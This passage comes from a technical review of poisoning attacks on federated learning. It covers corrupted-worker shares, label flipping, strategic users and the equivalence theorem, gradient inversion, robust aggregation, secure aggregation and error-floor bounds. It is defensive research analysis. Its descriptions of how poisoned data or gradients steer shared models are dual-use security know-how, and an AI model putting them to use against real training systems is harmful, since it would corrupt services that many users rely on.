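Elsewhere the paper gives different accuracy losses for FEMNIST, about 5 percentage points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning. It calls plain averaging "highly robust" on this evidence. That description is fair as a reply to earlier claims that one corrupted worker stops training altogether, but the paper also argues that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a commercial service.

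The model-poisoning figures also depend on the small number of workers per round. With 50 picked from 34,000 and 0.01% corrupted, a corrupted worker takes part in only two or three of the 500 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues score each run by the model's best accuracy in any round, so later damage does not count. If the server picked 1,000 workers per round, about 48 of the 500 rounds would include a corrupted one. They acknowledge that picking more workers strengthens this attack, and say production systems may pick up to 5,000. Their results therefore support plain averaging against false data on phones, but are weak evidence that it is safe against model poisoning.

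The case for simple defences is stronger. The paper tested norm-bounding, which shrinks any update above a set length, alongside the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which averages the updates closest to their neighbours. With up to 1% of workers corrupted, accuracy generally fell by less than a percentage point under all three. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of workers sending poisoned updates, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean and fell by less than 5 points under norm-bounding. Norm-bounding also needs far less computation because it checks each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 workers.

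Another simple defence is to limit how many examples each worker may use. Honest workers held about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, but the strongest data poisoning gave each corrupted worker 20,000 or 50,000, because more mislabelled examples produce a longer update. When corrupted workers held at most 100 times the honest average, the attacks had negligible effect on the robust rules, and their effect on plain averaging varied with the dataset. The phone's software can enforce the limit if the attacker poisons only the data, but an attacker who poisons the model can ignore it.

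Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, and only three of them include a robust rule.

### When one organisation is a large share

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that data poisoning is completely ineffective in cross-silo systems. In their tests, however, the corrupted parties were individual customers or patients who gave false data to an organisation. Even when these people were concentrated in a few organisations, the great majority of organisations stayed honest. They did not test a consortium in which one of the largest members has false labels throughout its data.

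*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested what happens when the largest members flip their labels. Plain averaging usually weights each update by the size of the worker's dataset, so these members had the most influence. The score is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing. When the largest member flipped its labels, the final score was 0.886 and 0.874 in two runs but 0.480 in the third. When the two largest members did, the scores were 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204.

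A small consortium can resist a corrupted member if the honest members agree. In *BRFID* (2026), three workers trained a detector of network intrusions, each contributing 100 decision trees that voted on every case. One worker flipped up to 60% of its labels. Its own model's accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the combined detector's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points, because the honest workers' 200 trees were almost always right and outvoted the other 100. If the two honest workers had disagreed, the corrupted one could have decided the vote.

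Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that banks and hospitals have contracts with one another and professionally maintained systems, so an attacker would struggle to break in and stay. This argument is persuasive for model poisoning but less so for data poisoning, since a hospital that buys bad labels from a contractor can corrupt its share of the training without any break-in.

### Fake accounts and shared software

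An attacker who cannot corrupt enough real phones may try to enrol fake ones. In a system with a million real phones, about 1,000 fake phones would make up 0.1% of the total, and 250,000 would make up 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep fake phones out, and argue that a company facing millions of them should improve its identity checks before it deploys federated learning.

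The health-records study supports this reply for organisations that can be identified. Its system rejected every fake member, and the model scored 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack. Norm clipping did not separate fake members from honest ones when the fake members trained on real records with flipped labels, because both produced their updates in the same way. But an identity check cannot help when a genuine member has false data, as the runs with the largest members showed.

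A harder objection is that a single cause may corrupt many phones. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) point out in *XFED* that malware or a tainted software update can reach many phones at once, and that the phones need not communicate afterwards. This removes much of the effort of running a botnet. If 5% of phones installed the tainted component, about 50 of every 1,000 selected would be corrupted, and almost every round would include some of them. A tainted data supplier could have the same effect without breaking into any phones.

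Shejwalkar and colleagues partly anticipate this, arguing that an insider at the app's maker who could corrupt a tenth or more of the phones could probably control the server too, and then no defence run by the server would help. That argument does not cover an outside company whose software or data many workers use. Mouri and colleagues cite malware such as Stuxnet and Joker as precedents. These show that hidden code can spread to chosen devices, but neither poisoned a federated model, so we can only guess how likely such an attack is.

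Recent papers still assume very different shares of workers under an attacker's control. *FIDELIS* (2025) proposes a blockchain-based defence. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) studies fake workers. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in systems that add noise for privacy.

| Study | Workers | Corrupted share |
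|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 1,000 to 34,000 | 0.01% to 0.1% judged plausible, up to 10% tested |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | 1% to 10% |
| Mouri and colleagues | up to 50,000 | 20% by default, 1% to 30% tested |
| Li and colleagues | 120 | 20% by default |
| *FIDELIS* | 50 to 150 | 25% by default, 5% to 45% tested |
| *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* | varies | one fake for every five genuine workers, or 17% of the total |

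*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* assumes only that fewer than half the workers are malicious. This is a condition for its defence to work, not an estimate of what attackers can do.

Chen and colleagues defend their lower range by citing the cost of corrupting devices and the random selection of workers. They calculate that if the server picks ten of 100 workers, an attacker needs to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a round. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular worker five times in a row. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 workers would have at least one in each of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time. In a simulation with 100 workers, a single compromised worker makes up 1% of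 the total, which is ten times the ceiling for data poisoning on phones.

Some backdoors still worked on images and text in the more realistic tests, though many attacks became erratic or visibly lowered ordinary accuracy. A small share of compromised workers is also less reassuring when an attack on a language model needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples.

Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough. In their phone-scale simulation, 500 of 50,000 workers took part in each round, and at the default share about 100 of those were corrupted. The disagreement is mostly about what share of corrupted workers is realistic. An operator has good reason to plan for a fraction of a per cent if it can rule out a common cause of compromise, but not if all its workers depend on the same supplier.

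### Secure aggregation hides individual updates

Updates can reveal private information about the data behind them, so some systems use secure aggregation to show the server only the sum. *DisAgg* (2026) describes one method, in which pairs of workers mask their updates. Suppose three workers' updates are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. Each pair of workers agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. With secrets of 40, 7 and 15, the workers might send 48, −23 and −16. The total is still 9, but the server cannot tell whether the updates were 1, 2 and 6 or 3, 3 and 3. It can compute the mean, which is 3 either way, but not the median, which is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. It also cannot trim or cluster the updates.

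*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that secure aggregation can handle thousands of workers per round and that Google has trained Gboard's language models with it. So in the system where a tiny corrupted share of workers is most plausible, the server may also be unable to inspect updates from individual phones. However, only four of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list support secure aggregation.

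Some checks are still possible when updates are hidden. The phone can shorten its own update before hiding it, which works against an attacker who only poisons data but not against one who has replaced the software. To address replaced software, *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a system called ACORN, in which workers prove cryptographically that a hidden update is within a permitted length or range. The proof stops oversized updates, but an update of normal length computed from false labels would pass.

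*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) instead evaluates only the combined model. As in AntiFLipper, the server relies on workers to test the model on their own data and report honestly. Here it uses the reports to adjust the reputation of every worker that took part in the previous round, so it never has to see an individual update. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions two other approaches, comparing encrypted updates and testing workers in groups. In a group test, a suspicious total from ten workers narrows the search more than one from 1,000, but it reveals more about each worker.

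### Noise that hides poisoned updates

Secure aggregation hides the updates but not what the finished model reveals about the data. Differential privacy limits this, usually by capping each gradient's length and adding random noise. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the local form, in which workers add the noise themselves and need not trust the server. A parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Changing one record can make any given message at most e^ε times as likely, or about 2.7 times for ε = 1. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

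Shortening updates limits an attacker's influence in the same way as norm-bounding, and the noise can drown out a weak backdoor. But the noise also makes honest updates differ more, which makes a poisoned one harder to detect.

Li and colleagues measured both effects on MNIST with ε = 1, testing six defences against a backdoor. When corrupted workers added the required noise, the backdoor was much weaker, but the defences could hardly distinguish their updates from honest ones and reduced its success little further. Several defences also discarded honest updates, which lowered the model's accuracy. When corrupted workers left the noise out, the backdoor succeeded almost every time without a defence, but two of the six defences removed the poisoned updates. Two others kept the poisoned updates and discarded honest ones. A data poisoner's updates include the noise, because the worker's intact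 software adds it automatically.

Li and colleagues also found that corrupted workers that coordinate can largely avoid this trade-off, with an average success rate of 90% against the six defences at moderate privacy settings. The countermeasures they tried all reduced accuracy or privacy. But the attack needs at least two corrupted workers in the same round, and their tests normally had six out of 30. In the example with a million phones, if 0.01% were corrupted, only about one round in 200 would include two or more.

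Wang and colleagues found that model poisoning can seriously damage training under local differential privacy, even with robust aggregation. They add that recovery may be difficult because each round uses up part of a worker's privacy allowance. If an attack ruins the model after honest workers have used up their allowances, they cannot readily train it again.

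## A strategic user who submits a crafted dataset

Shejwalkar and colleagues judged model poisoning harder than data poisoning because a model poisoner has to break into each phone and replace its messages. In some systems, an attacker can get the same effect without breaking into anything, because the attacker is also a worker. Recommendation and content-moderation systems learn from what their users watch, like, share and report, and some users have reasons to influence what everyone else sees. A company may want to promote a product, or a politician may want to suppress a story.

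In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) call an attacker who submits a crafted dataset a strategic user. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a dataset can bring the shared model to any target that invented gradients could.

### A shared model and a personal model for each user

Many of these systems keep a personal model for each user alongside the shared one. A user with few data leans on the shared model, while a user with many relies mostly on their own. Training makes a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

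Loss = Σ L(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

Both sums run over all N users. Dₙ is user n's dataset, θₙ is their personal model and ρ is the shared model. L measures how badly a personal model fits its user's data, and R is a penalty that grows with the distance between the personal and shared models. The usual penalty is λ‖ρ − θₙ‖², where a larger λ keeps the two models closer. A very large λ makes all the models nearly identical, which gives ordinary federated learning.

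In the federated version, as Farhadkhani and colleagues explain in their slides, users compute their personal models θₙ themselves and send only gradients to the server. Each gradient is that of the user's penalty with respect to the shared model ρ, which is 2λ(ρ − θₙ) for the squared distance. The server adds up the gradients and updates ρ.

Suppose each model is a single number that rates how abusive a certain word is. Four honest users with plenty of data have personal models of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Under the squared penalty, the shared model is their mean, 3. A fifth user wants the shared model to be 8. If that user submits honest data that give a personal model of 8, the mean rises only to 4. To raise it to 8, the user needs a personal model of 28.

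### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani and colleagues distinguish three ways to cheat:

- **Data poisoning:** the user makes up a dataset and then follows every instruction.
- **Model attack:** the user ignores the data, fixes the personal model at a chosen value and computes gradients from it.
- **Gradient attack:** the user sends a chosen gradient in each round and can adjust it as the shared model moves.

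The gradient attack is a form of model poisoning in which the server discards any gradient that no personal model could produce. Under the squared penalty, the server discards no gradients, because for every gradient there is a personal model that produces it.

The theorem takes the other users' datasets as given and considers any target for the shared model. It establishes that a converging gradient attack can bring the shared model to the target if and only if, for any margin ε above zero, some dataset can bring it to within ε of the target. It needs these conditions:

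- Each user's loss L is convex, which means roughly that it has the shape of a bowl, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck.
- The attack converges, so the gradients that the strategic user sends settle towards a fixed value. The server's step size is constant.
- The penalty is the squared distance, the plain distance or a smoothed version of the plain distance.
- Any user who supplies enough data gets the personal model that those data express.

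Farhadkhani and colleagues call the last condition local PAC* learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard notion in learning theory, and the asterisk means that they ignore computing time. Suppose a user labels records according to a preferred model. Given enough of these records, the system must learn a personal model that matches the preferred one to within any chosen margin of error, with any chosen chance of failure above zero. The number of records needed may depend on what the other users submit. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that personalised linear regression and logistic regression (a simple classifier) meet this condition.

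This guarantee appeals to honest users, who would have little reason to contribute if the system never learned what they wanted. It requires L to sum the errors on a user's records rather than average them, so that a user's influence grows with the number of records. In a test on Fashion-MNIST with 60% of the training labels randomised, one user held all 60,000 pictures and ten others held ten each. The ten users' own linear models had a mean accuracy of 80% with sums and 52% with averages. But summing also lets a strategic user gain influence by submitting more records.

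### From a gradient to a dataset

The proof turns a gradient attack into a model attack, then the model attack into a dataset. In the example with the abusive word, setting λ to 0.5 makes each gradient equal to the shared model minus the personal one.

1. The gradient attack holds the shared model at 8. There the honest users' gradients are 6, 5, 5 and 4, so the strategic user's gradient must have settled at −20 to cancel them.
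2. A personal model of 28 produces the same gradient, because 8 − 28 = −20. A user who fixes the personal model at 28 and follows the rules from then on therefore also holds the shared model at 8. Convexity ensures that there is no other point where the training could come to rest.
3. The user now labels a large number of records as somebody whose real opinion was 28 would label them. By the learning guarantee, the system learns a personal model close to 28, and the shared model ends up close to 8.

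In the other direction, any poisoned dataset produces some personal model, and the gradients computed from that model are themselves a gradient attack.

Step 3 assumes that the user can submit data expressing any model. As in the thermometer example, a range check limits the damage. If the server rejects ratings above 10, the strategic user can raise the shared model only to 4.4. There is no such obvious check for a classifier, because an extreme model still gives ordinary labels such as "abusive" or "acceptable", only with more certainty. The user may need many labels to express how extreme the model is.

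### How many records the attack needs

"Enough data" could mean an impractical amount. For linear regression under the squared penalty, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a single record suffices. But its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so a basic outlier check could catch it. The user can instead spread the attack over records of ordinary size, but the number of records needed then grows with the square of the number of users. Ignoring constants, a system with a million users would require a trillion records.

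The main experiment used a linear classifier on MNIST, with ten honest users holding 6,000 images each. The strategic user's target was a model with zero accuracy, which would label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, with 9 labeled as 0. In the gradient version, the user inferred the sum of the others' gradients from the shared model's last update and sent a gradient that would cancel it, which requires no access to anyone else's data. The shared model converged to the target. Farhadkhani and colleagues then converted the attack into a dataset of 2,000 records, one for every 30 honest ones, and the shared model again learned the false labels.

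The attack is harder than the figure of 2,000 records suggests. The poisoned pictures contained pixel values outside the range of real images, so a server that saw them could have rejected them immediately. When the researchers restricted pixels to the valid range, the attack needed about 100,000 records, even with only two honest users. Each of the 2,000 records also carried a probability for all ten digits, whereas an ordinary record has a single label. Training converged slowly, so the researchers started it near the expected result. The experiment therefore confirms that the poisoned model minimises the loss, but not that ordinary training would reach that model quickly.

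According to the paper, the number of records the attacker submits for a classifier should grow in proportion to the number of users. With a million honest users instead of ten, the attacker would submit 200 million records instead of 2,000. There would still be one for every 30 honest records, but the attacker's records would all come from one account unless the attacker spread them over many.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, show why it takes so many poisoned records to attack a classifier. They consider ordinary training on pooled data, with no personal models, and ask what share of poisoned records an attacker needs for training to produce a given target model. For linear regression, any share above zero is enough if records may take any value. For logistic regression, there is a threshold below which no set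 of poisoned records works. They measure each record's contribution by the inner product of its gradient and the target's parameters. A poisoned record can contribute at most about 0.28 in the attacker's favour. If honest records contribute an average of 0.028 against the target, the attacker needs at least one poisoned record for every ten honest ones.

This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, which puts no limit on how much data the strategic user submits. But it strengthens the case for capping the number of records per user, which Shejwalkar and colleagues tested. With a cap, however, an honest user could no longer be sure of getting the right personal model by supplying more data. A cap would also have made no difference in the main experiment, where the strategic user submitted a third as many records as each honest user.

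### A penalty that caps each user's pull

Farhadkhani and colleagues propose replacing the squared distance in the penalty with the distance itself, λ‖ρ − θₙ‖. Under the squared penalty, a user's pull on the shared model grows with the distance between that model and the user's personal model, so the user can gain influence by exaggerating. Under the unsquared penalty, the pull has length λ at any nonzero distance, and the server can discard any longer gradient. The smoothed version, λ√(1 + ‖ρ − θₙ‖²), has the same upper limit and avoids a sharp corner where the distance is zero.

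When the models are single numbers and every user has plenty of data, switching from the squared to the unsquared penalty replaces the mean with the median. With personal models of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 28, the shared model is 3, the same as if the fifth user had honestly submitted 8. In the MNIST experiment, the gradient attack that had succeeded completely against the squared penalty failed against the unsquared one.

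That test favoured the defence, because the ten honest users held random samples of the same pictures and so pulled the result in much the same direction. A strategic user can shift the result further when honest users disagree. If their models are 1, 2, 4 and 5, any value between 2 and 4 is a median, and a fifth user whose model is 28 makes the median 4. Farhadkhani and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack is not the best possible against this penalty. They cite earlier work showing that a user can still gain slightly by lying under the geometric median, which extends the median to many dimensions.

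The equivalence holds for the unsquared penalty too. A dataset can still match any converging gradient attack, but both now have much less room.

### An outlier or a minority

A gradient attack may be detectable because the user's messages react to the shared model in ways that no fixed dataset explains. Data poisoning leaves no such trace, and Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that the strategic user can hand over the entire dataset and prove that every computation on it was correct. They recommend training only on signed data, which provably come from a known source, but a genuine person can still sign a dishonest opinion.

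The server might still reject the dataset because it differs from everyone else's. This is defensible for handwritten digits, because anyone can look at a picture of a 3 labelled "4" and confirm that the label is wrong. In content moderation, there is often no such check. Suppose three users in a hundred report every comment containing a particular word. They may belong to a group for whom the word is a slur, though most people have never heard it used that way, or they may be running a campaign to suppress the name of a rival organisation. Either way, the server receives a small set of consistent datasets that disagree with the majority. The users can always reply that their labels are sincere, and Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that discarding such datasets as outliers may be unethical because it amounts to rejecting the views of minorities.

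The problem is the same as in image classification, where trimming removed the only worker with pictures of a 7, except that here even a person reading the records could not tell whether they were honest. The argument depends on applications where people legitimately disagree. The MNIST attack doesn't demonstrate this difficulty, because a person inspecting the data would have noticed its impossible pixel values.

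Capping each user's influence treats a campaigner and a member of a minority alike, so nobody has to decide who is sincere. But, like trimming, it also reduces the minority's influence on the shared model. Members of the minority keep their personal models, which a large enough dataset still determines. That helps with recommendations, where each person can get their own results, but not with moderation if everyone sees the same comments. A cap per user also fails against somebody who controls many accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Facebook alone reported removing about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

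### Neural networks and gradient inversion

The theorem doesn't cover deep neural networks. Their losses are not convex, and swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network does, so a user has no single preferred model for the system to learn. Farhadkhani and colleagues could apply their method only to the last layer of a pretrained network. In their test on CIFAR-10, the strategic user submitted the numbers that the earlier layers would output instead of images, and they concede that this is not quite data poisoning.

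Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, attacked whole neural networks with crafted images. They borrowed gradient inversion from privacy research, where a snooper who sees a worker's gradient searches for the images that produced it. A solution must exist there, because real images produced the gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues started instead from a malicious gradient and searched for images whose gradients came as close to it as possible, with no guarantee that any would come close.

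Their main network had 1.6 million parameters, while a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. A gradient attacker can choose all 1.6 million entries of the gradient, but someone who supplies a picture controls only the picture's values, and the network determines the resulting gradient. Valid pictures can therefore produce only a small part of the gradients that an attacker could invent. Allowing pictures to contain any numbers, including impossible colours, enlarges this set but still leaves out most gradients.

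Despite this, the strongest of the three converted attacks needed only 1% of poisoned records to ruin the network in three of four runs when the server used plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent. All the poisoned pictures had valid pixel values. The other two attacks did little more than slow training at that share. Against Multi-Krum, set to withstand 10% corrupted contributions, the strongest attack did severe damage with 5%.

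The data attack was much weaker than the gradient attack when training used Adam, a common method that rescales the gradients before each step. These are the best accuracies reached on CIFAR-10 under Adam with plain averaging, in per cent, where guessing scores 10:

| Poisoned share | Invented gradients | Poisoned pictures | Passes over the data before the best result, with poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
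| none | 67.1 | 67.1 | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2 | 66.3 | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 66.3 | 7 |
| 20% | 10.2 | 62.1 | 22 |

Bouaziz and colleagues also varied which pictures the attacker could use. They first allowed arbitrary pixel values, then only valid ones, then only pictures very close to a real one. The attack grew weaker with each restriction. Saving the best version of the model during training, instead of the last one, also limited the damage.

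El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, went further and let the attacker change only the labels, not the pictures. For a softmax classifier, they derived the choice of labels that most opposes the honest gradient in a given round. This lowered accuracy more than flipping the same number of labels at random, even with 5% of labels changed. For a fixed number of flips, the attack was often more damaging when the attacker could choose them from a larger pool of records. It also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, where the harm approached that of a well-known gradient attack. However, the trimmed mean dropped only the highest and lowest 10% of values, and most tests changed more than 10% of the labels.

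In both papers the attacker knows the current model and chooses new poison at every step. A user who submits one dataset before training cannot do this, which appears to make the attack much weaker. Lu and colleagues report that one of their earlier attacks, which fixed its data in advance, lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 5.5 percentage points with 3% poisoned data. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough. Gradient inversion is a realistic threat where a corrupted worker can replace its data between rounds, or where a service keeps learning from new submissions. The equivalence theorem proves what one fixed dataset can do to convex models, but gradient inversion doesn't show that the same holds for neural networks.

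### Whether the equivalence covers robust training

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues object in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) that the 2022 equivalence covers only ordinary averaging, not training with a robust rule. They are right about the server's step in the theorem, which adds up the gradients. If the server used a trimmed mean instead, a fixed model that reproduced the attacker's final gradient would still balance the other gradients at the target. But training would no longer minimise the loss, so the theorem does not guarantee that it would end at the target.

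The objection does not apply to everything in the paper. The theorem covers the unsquared penalty, which is also a robust method because it builds a kind of median into the loss while the server still computes a sum. Farhadkhani and colleagues also derive limits on what any algorithm can guarantee against poisoned datasets, whichever rule the server uses. For instance, with F strategic users among N, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model will be closer to the honest average than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between honest users. With one strategic user in five, that distance is a quarter of the largest disagreement.

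Boudou and colleagues prove that arbitrary messages can cause larger errors on unseen data than poisoned data can. This is compatible with the equivalence because it concerns a different quantity. The 2022 theorem is about whether some dataset can bring the shared model to a target, given the honest users' data, and it lets the attacker pick a different dataset whenever the honest data change. Boudou and colleagues consider how far the trained model moves when a single honest record changes and the poisoned data stay the same. An attacker who sends gradients can react to the changed record, but one who submits a fixed dataset cannot. Boudou and colleagues also assume that no record can produce a gradient above a certain length. The squared penalty in the 2022 paper sets no such limit, because with enough data the strategic user can move their personal model arbitrarily far and so make the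 gradient arbitrarily large.

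## Two groups of workers the server cannot tell apart

An honest minority with unusual data and a group of corrupted workers with false data can send the server identical messages. In their 2024 comparison of false data and arbitrary messages, Farhadkhani and colleagues use this fact to prove that some error remains whatever method the server uses and however long it trains.

### Ten workers and two right answers

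Suppose a server uses ten workers to estimate a single number, θ. For a worker that holds the value x, the loss is (θ − x)²/4. Workers 1 to 8 hold 0, and workers 9 and 10 hold 4. The server is told that at most two workers are corrupted, but not which ones. Its task is to find the estimate with the lowest average loss over the honest workers, which is the mean of their values.

Perhaps workers 1 to 8 are honest and an attacker gave workers 9 and 10 their 4s. The right answer is then 0. Or perhaps workers 9 and 10 are honest and have unusual data, and the attacker replaced the data of workers 7 and 8 with 0s. The honest workers then hold six 0s and two 4s, so the right answer is 1.

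In both cases every worker follows the protocol and computes its gradients from the value it holds, so all the messages are the same in every round. Training for longer doesn't help the server, and neither would a copy of all ten datasets. The table shows the excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest the honest workers could have had:

| Server's estimate | If workers 9 and 10 are corrupted | If workers 7 and 8 are corrupted |
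|---|---|---|
| 0 (median or trimmed mean) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 (plain mean) | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

An estimate of 0.5 leaves an excess loss of 0.0625 in both cases, and any other estimate does worse in one of them. Choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability is worse, with an average excess loss of 0.125 in each case. The plain mean has a smaller worst-case excess loss here than the trimmed mean only because the false values are moderate.

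### The error floor

The general result uses two quantities, ζ (zeta) and μ (mu). ζ measures heterogeneity. At every θ, the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the mean honest gradient is at most ζ². μ measures curvature, or how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. At every θ, the squared length of the mean honest gradient must be at least 2μ times the excess loss. If μ is small, the gradient can be small even when the loss is far above its minimum.

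In the example a worker's gradient is (θ − x)/2. If workers 9 and 10 are corrupted, the honest gradients are identical. If workers 7 and 8 are, six honest gradients lie 0.5 above their mean and two lie 1.5 below it, so the average squared distance is 0.75. Setting ζ to 1 covers both cases. By the definition above, μ is 1/2. (The paper's proof calls it 1, a slip of a factor of two that doesn't affect the general result.)

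For f corrupted workers out of n, Farhadkhani and colleagues place a group of f workers as far from the rest as ζ allows and repeat the argument. The excess loss in at least one of the two cases is then of order

(f/n) × (ζ²/μ).

This is the error floor, and it does not depend on the number of rounds. Halving ζ cuts the floor to a quarter of its value, and halving the corrupted share roughly halves it. With one corrupted worker in 100, the same construction gives the unusual worker a value of 19.9 instead of 4, but that worker moves the honest mean by only 0.2, and the floor drops to 0.0025.

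The floor for flipped labels scaled with the square of the corrupted share because Peng and colleagues limited how unusual any single honest worker could be. ζ limits only the average across honest workers, so a small minority of them can be more extreme.

A separate source of error does shrink with training. Workers usually compute each gradient from a few random records, so it varies around the gradient of their full data. If the variance is at most σ², corrupted workers can exploit this noise to cause an error of order ((1 + f)/n) × σ²/(μT) after T rounds. Doubling the number of rounds halves this error, but adding workers may hardly reduce it if the same share is corrupted. With no corrupted workers, the factor (1 + f)/n falls from 0.1 to 0.001 as the number of workers grows from ten to 1,000. If a fifth of the workers are corrupted, it falls only from 0.3 to 0.201.

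### False records at every worker

The same argument works inside a single dataset. A worker with eight records of 0 and two of 4 can't tell which records are false, just as the server couldn't tell which workers were. If b of the m records at every worker are false, and f workers are wholly corrupted as well, the floor becomes

(f/n) × (ζ²/μ) + (b/m) × (σ²/μ),

again ignoring constants. Here σ² limits how much the gradients of genuine records vary within one worker.

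Wholly corrupted workers do more harm than scattered false records when data differ greatly between workers. If ζ² is 4 and σ² and μ are both 1, the formula gives 0.4 for wholly corrupting 10% of workers and 0.1 for corrupting 10% of the records at every worker. If the workers are hospitals, a scattered false record has to look like it belongs to one of that hospital's patients, while a wholly corrupted dataset only has to look like it came from some hospital, and hospitals may treat very different diseases. Scattered false records do more harm when workers hold similar data but the records within each worker vary widely.

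To reach this floor, each honest worker sends a trimmed mean of its records' gradients, and the server takes a trimmed mean of the messages.

### A method that reaches the floor

A lower bound might be too optimistic about what a defence can achieve. To rule this out, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that one training method brings the error down to the same order, even when corrupted workers send arbitrary messages. The server combines the messages with a trimmed mean. The workers send momentum, a running average of their gradients:

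new momentum = β × old momentum + (1 − β) × new gradient.

In a long training run, β is 0 for the first half, so workers send plain gradients. In the second half, the server gradually reduces its step size and β rises towards 1.

Momentum helps because the random errors in successive gradients partly cancel. If β stayed at 0.9 and the model barely moved, the variance of the noise would fall to about a nineteenth of that in a single gradient. Honest messages would then lie closer together, and a corrupted message that escaped trimming could do less damage. But averaging over rounds cannot remove lasting differences between the workers' data, so the floor contains ζ, while the error due to σ disappears with enough training.

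The lower bound holds even if compromised workers can only falsify their data, and the upper bound holds even if they can send any message. Both bounds have order (f/n)(ζ²/μ), so arbitrary messages raise the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

The theorem's constants are loose. For the ten workers above, it guarantees an excess loss of at most 24 after long training, which is 384 times the lower bound of 0.0625. The trimmed mean's worst result in the table was 0.25. The theorem therefore shows how the error grows with the corrupted share and with heterogeneity, but it can't predict the damage in a particular system. It also assumes that the attacker may choose any false data, and it covers only untargeted attacks.

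The upper and lower bounds on training time also differ. Let L be the greatest curvature of the loss. The condition number K = L/μ is 1 when the loss is shaped like a round bowl and large when it is shaped like a long, narrow valley. The lower bound comes from an example with K = 1, while the upper bound on the number of rounds has an extra factor of K in the part due to noise. At K = 100, the method may therefore need 100 times as many rounds for that part as the lower bound requires. This gap does not affect the order of the floor. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the upper bound is the correct one for the class of losses they study.

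Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, measuring error by the size of the gradient. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, their bounds on the floor and on the training time match up to logarithmic factors. They claim the same in the abstract for strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, but in the paper's table for that case, the bounds on the floor differ by a factor of √K and the noise parts of the training-time bounds differ by a factor of K^1.5. At K = 100, these factors are 10 and 1,000.

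### What breaks at one half, and sometimes earlier

If five of ten workers may be corrupted, five could hold 0 and the other five a million, and either five could be the honest ones. The values within each group are identical, so the server cannot rule out either group even if ζ is zero. The possible error has no limit, because the two groups need not overlap when f = n/2, and ζ then does not limit how far apart they can be. With two corrupted workers, the two possible honest groups had six members in common, and ζ limited how far each group's other two members could be from those six.

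Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that the guarantee can fail well before that, because a fixed ζ is unrealistic even for simple problems. In their linear regression example, the model predicts θ times the input. One honest worker has a record with input 1 and target 0, and another has a record with input 0 and target 1. With half the squared error as the loss, their gradients are θ and 0. The difference between them grows with the size of θ, so no single ζ can bound it for every θ.

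They therefore replace ζ² with G² + B² times the squared length of the mean honest gradient, which lets heterogeneity grow as the model moves away from its optimum. Training can then withstand the attack only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

For the two workers in the example B is 1, so a system whose honest workers differed in this way could withstand corruption in fewer than a third of its workers. With B = 3 the limit is one in eleven. The error grows quickly near the limit, because its lower bound is proportional to f/(n − (2 + B²)f). For ten workers and B = 1, that fraction is 0.5 with two corrupted workers and 3 with three, and with four there is no guarantee.

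These are worst cases. Allouah and colleagues ran a regression test with seven honest workers, each holding a single different record, and three corrupted ones. They tried four kinds of attack, and training with a robust rule succeeded. But they also report that training can break down when far fewer than half of the workers are corrupted.

### Many sources with few records each

Much of the theory of learning from many sources concerns how much data each source must supply, under the assumption that honest sources resemble one another.

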